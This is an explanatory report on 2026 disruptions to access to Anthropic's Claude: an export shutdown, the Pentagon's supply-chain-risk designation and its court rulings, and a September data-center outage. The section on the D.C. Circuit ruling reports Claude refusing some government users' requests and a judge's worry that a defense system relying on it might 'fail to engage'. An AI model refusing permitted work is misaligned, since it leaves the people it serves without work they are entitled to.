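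OpenAI gained little in June. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) puts the share of businesses paying OpenAI at 39.5%, down 0.1 percentage points in the month. Anthropic's share rose 1.4 points to 42.4%, even though its best model was unavailable for more than half of June. Ramp's shares don't reflect how much each business uses, so a company that kept its Anthropic account but sent half its work elsewhere would not affect them. Vercel's data show a modest shift in spending on its gateway. Anthropic's share fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. Anthropic's share had been about 61% in April too, so some of the fall may be ordinary fluctuation.

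Hammond (2026) reports in the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the government's action, and then recovered. By July its sales were running at $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May. OpenAI's stronger growth came later in the summer, when both GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 were available to everyone and GPT-5.6 cost much less. The shutdown therefore seems to have cost Anthropic some sales without giving OpenAI many lasting customers.

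### Z.ai's lucky weekend

Z.ai, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, announced its GLM-5.2 model on Saturday, June 13, the day after the shutdown. On Monday its shares, which trade in Hong Kong under the name Knowledge Atlas, rose as much as 48% and closed up 32.8% at HK$1,457 (Chang, *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*). The company took advantage of the timing, writing on social media that some leading models "can suddenly become unavailable" and that it believed in "a different path" (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*).

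The share price alone can't show how much of Zhipu's rise was due to the shutdown at Anthropic, because the shutdown and Zhipu's new model both became public while the Hong Kong exchange was closed for the weekend. On Monday, Bank of America also began covering the company with a "buy" rating, according to Bao's *Zhipu shares surge 33% as Wall Street boosts China AI bets*. The shares closed well above the bank's HK$1,250 target that day, so investors were reacting to more than its advice. In its filing to the exchange, Knowledge Atlas' *Launch of GLM-5.2* (2026), the company predicts that the new model will increase use of its API and does not mention Anthropic.

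Zhipu's shares kept rising, reaching HK$2,980 on June 22, about twice the previous Monday's close, and the company began to consider selling new shares, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu weighs multibillion-dollar raise after 2,000% surge*. If the shutdown contributed even slightly to the rise, it made raising money cheaper for a Chinese rival.

The evidence that Fable 5's users moved to GLM-5.2 is weaker. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) uses traffic data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. Anthropic's share of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last week of June, while Z.ai's rose from zero to 6.7%. The analysis concludes that Z.ai took most of what Anthropic lost.

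Both starting points are misleading. Z.ai started at nearly 2% of the total, not zero, because the same analysis records its older model handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. Anthropic's 20.7% share came in a launch week. Anthropic handled roughly 4.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week before Fable 5 launched and 5.6 trillion in the last week of June. Its traffic grew by more than a fifth, though the whole market grew by about a third.

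The daily figures are also evidence against a rush from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2. From Saturday, June 13, to Monday, June 15, Fable 5 was unavailable and GLM-5.2 had not yet reached OpenRouter. Z.ai's traffic was below its early-June average on all three days, then jumped on Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 arrived. Z.ai's older model was a poor substitute for Fable 5, so the low traffic proves little about where Fable 5's users went. But it does suggest that the arrival of GLM-5.2 affected Z.ai's traffic more than the absence of Anthropic's model did.

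### Cheaper models were already winning customers

American companies' use of Chinese models rose throughout 2026. Most of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the available measures often treat "Chinese" and "open-weight" as nearly the same thing.

| Measure | Before the shutdown | June | After Fable 5 returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models' share of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter | More than 30% in every week from February 8 | More than 30% | 57% to 63% in July |
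| Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway | 11% in April | 29% | 36% in July, 62% on August 22 |
| Share of Ramp's AI-buying businesses that pay for a platform offering many models, including open-weight ones | 4.5% in January | 5.8% | 6.1% in July |

The OpenRouter figures come from Quartz (2026), Fortune (2026) and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). These sources draw on different estimates, so the jump in July may partly reflect a difference in method. The August figure comes from Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

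DeepSeek, the most popular Chinese developer on Vercel's gateway, went from under 1% of tokens to 17% in May, before the shutdown, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). Open-weight models then more than doubled their share between June 24 and August 22, mostly after Fable 5 was back. This timing is evidence against fear of losing access as the cause, since that fear should have produced the steepest growth while Fable 5 was offline or soon after. But companies take time to change suppliers, so part of the summer's growth could be a delayed reaction to the shutdown.

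The price differences are large enough to explain most of the shift to Chinese models, though. In July a million output tokens cost $50 from Fable 5, $15 from Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and $4.40 from GLM-5.2. Several American developers had also switched from flat subscriptions to charging by the token, Digital Today reports, and customers such as Walmart and Uber responded by capping their staff's use of AI or steering them to cheaper models. Companies that explained why they had moved work to Chinese models cited cost. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it had halved its AI spending, and the delivery company DoorDash said it got better quality at a lower cost by giving "lower-level work" to Kimi. By August, the analysts and investors whom Hammond interviewed thought price and performance mattered more than politics in customers' choice of models.

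Counting tokens also exaggerates how much business the American developers lost. Companies send their bulk work to cheap models, so open-weight models accounted for 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in June but less than 4% of the spending. Ramp finds that businesses using many-model platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as a typical AI-buying business. Of these businesses, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so they were adding suppliers rather than replacing them.

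### Responses abroad

Foreign governments had the most reason to react, since the order was aimed at keeping the models from foreigners. Their clearest actions were attempts to regain access to the American models. The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union also negotiated with the White House, since Anthropic could not restore access by itself.

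European calls for independence from American AI mostly went no further than statements. On June 14 a European Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that US export controls "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that the Commission was studying the effects on European users (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The next day the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published *Dependence Day?* (2026), which proposes ways to reduce Europe's reliance on foreign technology. French politicians urged more support for Mistral, the leading European developer, and the European AI Forum, an industry group, demanded a summit. Money and electricity are harder to arrange, and The Decoder points out that Europe lacks the large data centers and power generation it would need.

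Sung Kim, founder of the Korean developer Upstage, called for South Korea to become as self-reliant as possible, but the country's state-backed competition to build Korean models was already under way. Gordon reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defenses. That would have left Japan relying on another American company, and ten days later OpenAI needed the US government's agreement on which customers could try its newest model.

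It is hard to find large firms outside the United States that dropped American models because of the shutdown. The nearest case is Thomson Reuters, the information company based in Toronto. In August it said it would move document-review work from Claude to an in-house model built on Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. But its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, attributed the decision to cost and the benefits of specializing a model, according to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). Other firms may have made backup plans without announcing them.

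### Whether an open-weight model is safer

Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its developer or the developer's government decides. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the June 12 order might have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies, but a British hospital that already had one could have kept running it. For the same reason, no one could recall an open-weight model that really was dangerous.

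Few users get this protection, because running a leading model takes extensive hardware. GLM-5.2 needs a cluster of specialized chips or a workstation with a lot of memory, and Tom's Hardware considers Z.ai's API the most practical way to use it. A company that uses the API depends on Z.ai much as Fable 5's customers depended on Anthropic, and it also sends its data to a Chinese company. Vercel's 29% figure covers four Chinese developers that serve their own models through its gateway and could switch off their services overnight.

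Even so, customers who rent an open-weight model have an advantage over those who rented Fable 5. If Z.ai closed its API, another company could serve the same model from its own machines, whereas nobody could offer Fable 5 once Anthropic had withdrawn it. But the alternative hosts may not be very independent of one another. Nolan reports that Moonshot was negotiating in August to offer Kimi K3 on the clouds of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which all resell Claude. If the United States banned Chinese models, a possibility Fortune (2026) raises, all three would probably have to drop Kimi K3 at once.

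*Total Recall*, an analysis by the research firm Forrester, calls the urge to switch to a non-American provider "understandable and wrong". It argues that European and Chinese models have governments behind them too, and that a company that switches only moves the risk. The company would still need chips, data centers and electricity that others control.

This is a good argument against replacing an American model with a Chinese one, but a much weaker argument against having both, and Forrester itself recommends foreign and locally run models as backups. Suppose that each of two models has a 5% chance of being withdrawn in a given year, for unrelated reasons. A company that switches from one to the other still has a 5% chance of losing its only model, while a company that can use either has a 0.25% chance of losing both that year. The backup may be less capable, since DeepSeek estimates its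 own models are three to six months behind the best, but it is still good enough for a lot of work.

This calculation is weakest in its assumption of "unrelated reasons". A dispute between Washington and Beijing could lead the United States to restrict exports of its own models and ban Chinese ones in the same month. A company in Germany could then lose the American model and keep the Chinese one. A company in Ohio would lose the Chinese model, and could lose the American one too if its developer again had no way to check users' nationality.

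## The Pentagon's order against Anthropic, and why cloud providers kept Claude

On February 27, 2026, more than three months before the June shutdown, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military and supply much of the computing power that Claude runs on. If they had followed his announcement literally, every Claude model could have gone offline. All three said within about a week that Claude would stay available for work outside the Defense Department.

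### The dispute over two uses

The Pentagon had used a special version of Claude since March 2025. The contract prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance can do.

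Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would keep its products out of military systems, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The judge later counted the inconsistency between these threats against him, since a company can hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

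Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, written for their law firm's clients, that neither man cited a law.

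### What literal obedience would have meant

"Any commercial activity" includes both buying and selling. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have had to stop reselling Claude through their clouds and remove it from their own products, such as Microsoft's office software. They would also have had to stop renting machines to Anthropic.

Losing the three resellers would have cost Anthropic almost half its revenue, and losing their machines would have put much of the rest at risk. To recover, it would have needed a supplier with a vast number of AI chips and no military customers, and few if any existed.

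Customers would have had no time to prepare. In June, Fable 5's users could fall back on an older Claude model, but here customers would have had to leave Claude altogether. Most of Anthropic's traffic would then have moved to rival developers at once, with a serious risk of overloading them.

The order as written would also have hurt the Pentagon by cutting off its access to Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months, but the Pentagon got Claude through partner companies' platforms, and his post forbade those partners to deal with Anthropic. In court, Anthropic stressed a similar contradiction between requiring it to keep supplying Claude and banning other contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States was about to go to war with Iran and would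 use Claude in its operations there, so Hegseth probably did not want to cut off the military's access.

### The narrower formal orders

On March 3, Hegseth made two formal determinations under different procurement laws, and Anthropic received notice the next day. One relied on section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those that control weapons or handle intelligence. The other relied on section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

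On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Pentagon offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' work for the Pentagon. Contractors could still use Claude for other customers. Neither determination stopped a cloud company from renting machines to Anthropic or selling Claude to a hospital.

But Hegseth never withdrew his post. When a judge considered blocking the post's demand on contractors, the government's lawyer refused to agree to the block and said the Pentagon would "take action as needed". Mortlock and colleagues had warned on March 2 that the demand seemed to go beyond the law but that the Pentagon could enforce it informally. They could not rule out threats to designate other companies that kept working with Anthropic. The Pentagon also has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so a cloud provider that ignored Hegseth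 risked losing its next military contract without being told why.

### Who stayed and who left

On Thursday, March 5, Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that Claude could remain available to all its customers except the Pentagon. Google and Amazon made similar statements the next day, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). All three companies commented through spokespeople and published nothing themselves, as The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* notes.

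The companies did give way on military work. Amazon said it was helping customers move all Pentagon work that used Claude to "alternatives running on AWS" (quoted in Spiegelstuff, 2026). Amazon could therefore comply with the formal order and keep those customers, who would rent a different model from it.

The defense contractor Lockheed Martin said it would "follow the President's and the Department of War's direction" and look to other model providers, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). Some other defense contractors told their employees to switch to alternatives such as OpenAI. These companies were dropping Anthropic for their own use, so Anthropic lost sales but no one else lost access.

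A correlated withdrawal did occur among civilian federal agencies. On the day of Trump's post, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, the AI platform it provides them. The personnel office blocked Claude at once, and over the next week the Treasury, Homeland Security and several other departments removed or blocked it. All of them were responding to an order from the president, which they could not easily refuse.

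Much of the harm fell on Anthropic. More than 100 business customers contacted the company to express fear or confusion about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-defense work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Some contractors also had to rebuild products that contained Claude. But O'Brien and Toropin report that the publicity also brought Anthropic more than a million consumer sign-ups a day that week.

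### Why the cloud providers stayed

The timing suggests the legal reading mattered a great deal. For six days, while Hegseth's post was the main guide to what he wanted, none of the three companies announced a position. Microsoft announced its position the day after Anthropic received the formal notice, and both Microsoft and Google based their statements on what the designation covered. Amodei gave the same interpretation that Thursday, saying the notice applied only to Claude's use as a "direct part of" military contracts.

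However, the law allowed the cloud providers to keep Claude but did not require them to. It also allowed Lockheed to keep using Claude in any civilian work, yet Lockheed announced that it would look for alternatives without distinguishing civilian work from Pentagon work. Lockheed depends far more on the Pentagon than Amazon, Google or Microsoft does, so it had more to lose by testing how far Hegseth would go.

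The cloud providers also had money at stake. Google had invested about $3 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft had committed up to $5 billion, according to Communicate Online's *Google, Microsoft continue non-defense work with Anthropic after Pentagon blacklist*. Amazon was also a major investor. Cutting off Anthropic would have damaged each company's investment and lost it one of its largest buyers of computing power. That was a good reason to read the order narrowly, but it is hard to say how much it mattered, because there is no big reseller of Claude without a stake in Anthropic to compare them with.

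Dependence on Claude explains more of the difference between the companies that stayed and those that left. Lockheed expected "minimal impacts" because it did not rely on any single model supplier. Microsoft told a federal court in March that an immediate ban could force technology companies to quickly rework their products and military agreements (Johnivan, 2026, *Why Microsoft Is Fighting the Pentagon Over Anthropic Ban*).

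The Pentagon had strong reason to obey its own secretary, but on March 17 its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start replacing the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Agencies that dropped Claude within hours presumably relied on it much less.

Microsoft's announcement also made it safer for Google and Amazon to follow, since the Pentagon would find it much harder to punish three of its main cloud suppliers than one. But Heise's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft strengthen Anthropic's position* says the companies took their positions independently. Lawyers at Google and Amazon had probably reached their conclusions before Microsoft's announcement, because one day is very little time for a legal review. Microsoft's example may have affected when the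 others went public more than what they decided.

It is harder to know what would have happened if Microsoft had announced on Thursday that it was dropping Claude. Companies are more likely to imitate each other when they think leaving is safer than staying, and Microsoft's exit would have made staying look more dangerous. But Google and Amazon would still have had the same legal advice and investments, so they might well have stayed.

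Most likely, the formal notice allowed the cloud providers to keep offering Claude lawfully, and their investments and customers gave them reason to do so. Their decision doesn't suggest that they would defy a binding order. In June, Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access to Fable 5 to comply with such an order, and Amazon did so the same evening.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two determinations in separate courts on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's post. On April 8, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 determination. The appeals judges thought the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war outweighed the financial risk to one company. From then on, the Pentagon could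 keep Claude out of contractors' military work but could not enforce Hegseth's broader demand.

The final rulings left the same division in place.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
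| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27: the designation was unlawful | September 25: the determination was lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against it | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Lin ruled that Hegseth exceeded his authority by demanding that contractors end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorized the demand and asked her to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. She declined, finding that he had issued a final order. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She read section 3252 as dealing with covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly disagreed about contract terms.

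Lin granted only part of what Anthropic asked for. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action or had not acted at all. The Pentagon also remained free to choose another AI supplier. But Lin refused the government's request to delay her injunction for seven days.

The Pentagon had first justified the designation partly by citing a fear that Anthropic would itself withdraw Claude. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, wrote that the company could try to disable the model or change its behavior during a military operation. But the California court found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government presented no evidence to the contrary. The government later argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future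 version.

Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority counted this as manipulating the product. Claude had refused some government users' requests. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably worried that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also found that prompt notice after the decision satisfied due process and that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions.

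Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so the law covers only subversive or deceptive acts. Under a broader reading, she warned, a contractor that insists in good faith on lawful restrictions must give in or risk being designated a national security threat.

The two courts could disagree about whether Anthropic was a risk because the statutes are worded differently. Their findings on motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for speaking out, while the D.C. majority saw no causal link between the company's advocacy and its exclusion.

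Henderson's warning seems justified. National Law Review points out that the majority's reading would let the government treat an online software company as a supply chain risk because the company can cut off customers who don't pay. Almost every company that sells access to a model through an API can do that.

The surviving order may also lead more companies to drop Claude than it requires. It forbids contractors to use Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of" a Pentagon contract. That clearly covers a weapons engineer who designs parts with Claude, but less clearly covers Claude-based accounting software that handles the whole company's bills. National Law Review predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the question.

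Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had "transformed a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of November 20, the court had not announced a decision. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

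On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Asked for his reason, he cited Anthropic's terms of service, which he said kept the military's suppliers from using Claude to develop weapons.

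## The overlapping outages of September 3, 2026 and the shared data center

In March, Anthropic's cloud providers kept renting it machines despite pressure from the Pentagon. On September 3, 2026, Anthropic seems to have accidentally lost service from a different supplier for a few hours. Claude began failing within minutes of Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI, which rents Anthropic a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. OpenAI's ChatGPT failed about 80 minutes after Claude. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its Memphis site, but Anthropic has not publicly linked it to Claude's problems.

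These were outages, not withdrawals, because none of the three companies chose to stop serving anyone. But from early 2027, SpaceX, whose subsidiary SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, can take the machines back on 90 days' notice.

### The morning in Pacific Time

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and WIRED give the times the companies reported. Two IsDown pages that copy Anthropic's status notices, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), add the steps between those times.

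| Pacific Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:37 to 5:56 a.m. | Claude Sonnet 5 returns errors until Anthropic fixes the problem |
| 6:23 | Anthropic reports errors in Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 |
| 6:30 | SpaceXAI reports that Grok is failing |
| 6:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause |
| 7:43 | ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, begin to fail |
| 8:17 | OpenAI applies a fix |
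| 8:25 | Anthropic says only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are still affected |
| 9:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 10:05 | SpaceXAI reports that Grok is working again |

Anthropic's problems affected its website, its API and its tools for programmers and office workers. Grok failed on the web, phones and the social network X, and through its API.

OpenAI's times are less certain than they appear in the table. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) logs OpenAI's first notice at 7:58, the fix at 8:50 and the end of the incident at 9:55. OpenAI probably posted its notices late and corrected the times afterwards. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) supports this, since it records user complaints 16 minutes before the official notice. If that notice came at 7:58, the complaints began at 7:42, almost exactly when OpenAI says the fault began.

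All three services were failing together for between 34 and 93 minutes. The lower figure runs from 7:43 to OpenAI's fix at 8:17. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) gives the higher figure, which matches the time from 7:43 until Claude recovered. Xinhua reports that OpenAI's status page recorded another period of errors later, so some people still had trouble with ChatGPT after the fix.

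Ticong's headline also includes Google's Gemini because some users complained about it that morning. Google never confirmed a problem, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok suffer overlapping service outages* notes that Google's service history shows no Gemini incident that day. A few users of services this large are likely to be reporting errors at any hour, and more probably do so when outages are in the news.

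Many businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. Their staff could fall back on ChatGPT for the first 80 minutes of the Claude outage, but then it failed while several Claude models were still down. Products that use OpenAI's API may have been less affected. OpenAI's statement to the press mentioned only ChatGPT and Codex, though IsDown also lists APIs among the affected components.

### Whether one fault caused several failures

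When several companies' services fail at once, the cause is usually a supplier they share, such as a cloud provider or a company that carries traffic between users and servers. Six weeks earlier, on July 23, OpenAI had an outage that OpenAI (2026) attributes to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. The failure disrupted traffic into and out of one region, and the provider's automatic defenses against attack then set off a second round of failures.

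There is little sign of such a fault on September 3. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their clouds, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, told ITPro that its services were running normally. Two services that depend on the same broken network should fail within minutes of each other, but ChatGPT kept working for 80 minutes after Claude's first errors. OpenAI had blamed a supplier in July, but this time its spokesperson told WIRED that a "routing error" was responsible.

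The Memphis data center is a much better supported explanation, at least for the Claude and Grok outages. SpaceX wrote on X that afternoon that Grok's problems followed "an outage at our Memphis compute center", and apologized to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic is the most likely partner, since the other large customer on record, Google, was not due to begin payments until October, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Projects $1T in SpaceX Revenue After Spending $16B on A.I* (2026). Anthropic and SpaceXAI also reported trouble within seven minutes of each other. Many Claude users were told the service was overloaded, as one would expect if Anthropic had lost part of its capacity and the remaining machines could not handle every request.

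Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED. Elsewhere, it blamed only an "infrastructure issue", which could mean a failure in Memphis or in Anthropic's own systems. Claude Sonnet 5 had also failed briefly almost an hour before SpaceXAI reported any problem with Grok. That earlier failure may have been unrelated or an early sign of the same fault.

It is also unclear which building failed. SpaceX has two large data centers in the Memphis area, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, so Grok was presumably running elsewhere, and a fault confined to that building should have affected only Claude. Both services could have failed if the fault was in Colossus 2, where Anthropic rents some capacity, or in something the two sites share, such as a network connection.

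Claude recovered 49 minutes before Grok did, and most Claude models were back well before that. This could mean that the two faults were separate, or that Anthropic moved its customers' requests to machines at Amazon or Google without waiting for SpaceXAI to finish repairs.

The Memphis outage probably caused most of Claude's trouble, because the seven-minute gap and the apology to partners would otherwise be an unlikely coincidence. A technical account from Anthropic or SpaceXAI could confirm or rule this out, but neither company appears to have published one. OpenAI published a write-up of its own incident, according to its status page.

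Because of this silence, customers can't tell whether Claude and Grok run at the same site, so they can't judge whether one is a sensible fallback for the other. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear cause, businesses can't assess how concentrated their dependence is or how likely the failure is to recur. Unlike in June, customers who bought Claude through Amazon may not have noticed the outage, since Amazon reported no downtime.

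### Whether Claude's users overloaded ChatGPT

ITPro mentions a theory circulated on X that people who could not use Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits the theory, and OpenAI is the most obvious alternative for Claude's customers. If the theory is right, the September 3 outages involved both a common cause and overload spillover.

OpenAI's explanation is different, and the error messages support it. According to IsDown, ChatGPT users mostly saw "404" errors, which mean a server answered but could not find the requested page. An overloaded service more often responds slowly, times out or returns a busy error, as Claude did that morning. A routing fault that sends requests to the wrong place would naturally produce 404 errors.

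However, a routing error and an overload can happen together. OpenAI (2026) describes an outage on July 14 in which the company changed how it routed web traffic and accidentally concentrated it on a small part of its capacity. Those machines were overloaded for about 40 minutes, and OpenAI does not mention unusual demand from outside. If OpenAI made a similar mistake on September 3, extra visitors from Claude would have made the effects worse without having caused the fault.

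ChatGPT began to recover at 8:17, while Grok and some Claude models were still down, which suggests that displaced users were not the problem. This evidence is weakened by the fact that most Claude models were working again by 8:25, so some displaced users may have returned to Claude around the time ChatGPT improved.

Coincidence is a reasonable explanation for ChatGPT's outage that morning. OpenAI wrote up at least two outages in July. At that rate, the chance of one starting in any given three-hour period is about 1 in 125, or somewhat higher on a weekday morning, when engineers are making changes and traffic is heavy. That chance is small on any one day, but several big AI services have occasional outages, and some will overlap without being connected. OpenAI could test the spillover theory by publishing its traffic for the hour before 7:43. Without those figures, the routing error is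 the better-supported explanation.

### The terms of the rental

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that the site's chips are equivalent to 276,000 Nvidia H100s and draw 340 megawatts, and that installing them, including the buildings and surrounding equipment, cost $12.9 billion. Anthropic announced on May 6 that it would use all of the site's capacity, and it later turned out to have booked part of Colossus 2 as well.

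The companies have since changed the terms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the original terms on May 20, from the prospectus for SpaceX's stock market listing. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's final June prospectus with the one Anthropic filed in October.

| Filing | Price | When either side may give 90 days' notice |
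|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, May 20 | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | No waiting period mentioned |
| SpaceX, June 12 | The same | After the first three months |
| Anthropic, October 26 | About $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, expected in December | After January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another |

Under the June terms, SpaceX could have given notice from about August. If those terms still applied on September 3, Anthropic was relying that morning on machines it could have lost by early December. But the longer terms may already have applied, since the filing says only that the companies made and amended their agreements between May and October. SpaceX can now end the first agreement no earlier than around April 2027.

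SpaceX wanted to be able to leave. Musk wrote on May 28 that the short term was "our request, not Anthropic's". A few days later SpaceX had to explain to the Securities and Exchange Commission why it had not filed the agreements with its prospectus. It answered that its business did not depend on them, that either party could end them "without adverse contractual consequences", and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed" to other customers or to SpaceX's own models. SpaceX had a legal reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic, but its claim about finding other customers is plausible, since Google had agreed to pay it $920 million a month for computing power.

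### Musk's post and the contract

Around the time of the announcement in May, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) reproduces the post in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* and remarks that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, which creates a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic.

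A post on social media doesn't change a signed contract. Neither the passage Willison quotes from SpaceX's May filing nor the passages Cape Fear Advisors quotes from later filings contain a condition about harming humanity. The full agreements may contain other terms, including the usual clauses that let a cloud provider suspend a customer for misuse. But if they contain nothing like what Musk described, SpaceX would breach the contract by switching off the machines on those grounds.

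This will matter less from early 2027, because once SpaceX can give notice, it will not need to show that Claude has harmed anyone, or even that Musk thinks so. The post is better read as a sign of what might lead him to use the termination right. His opinion of Anthropic has also changed quickly before. He used to call the company "Misanthropic", then wrote in May that he had spent time with its senior staff and been impressed.

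SpaceXAI has ended other services at short notice. The night before Anthropic announced the rental, SpaceXAI told developers it would retire Grok 4.1 Fast and several other models on May 15. One customer, who had just paid to move to Grok 4.1 Fast, complained of getting less than two weeks' notice and no cheap alternative. Willison wondered whether those models had been running at Colossus 1. If so, SpaceXAI dropped its own small customers to make room for Anthropic.

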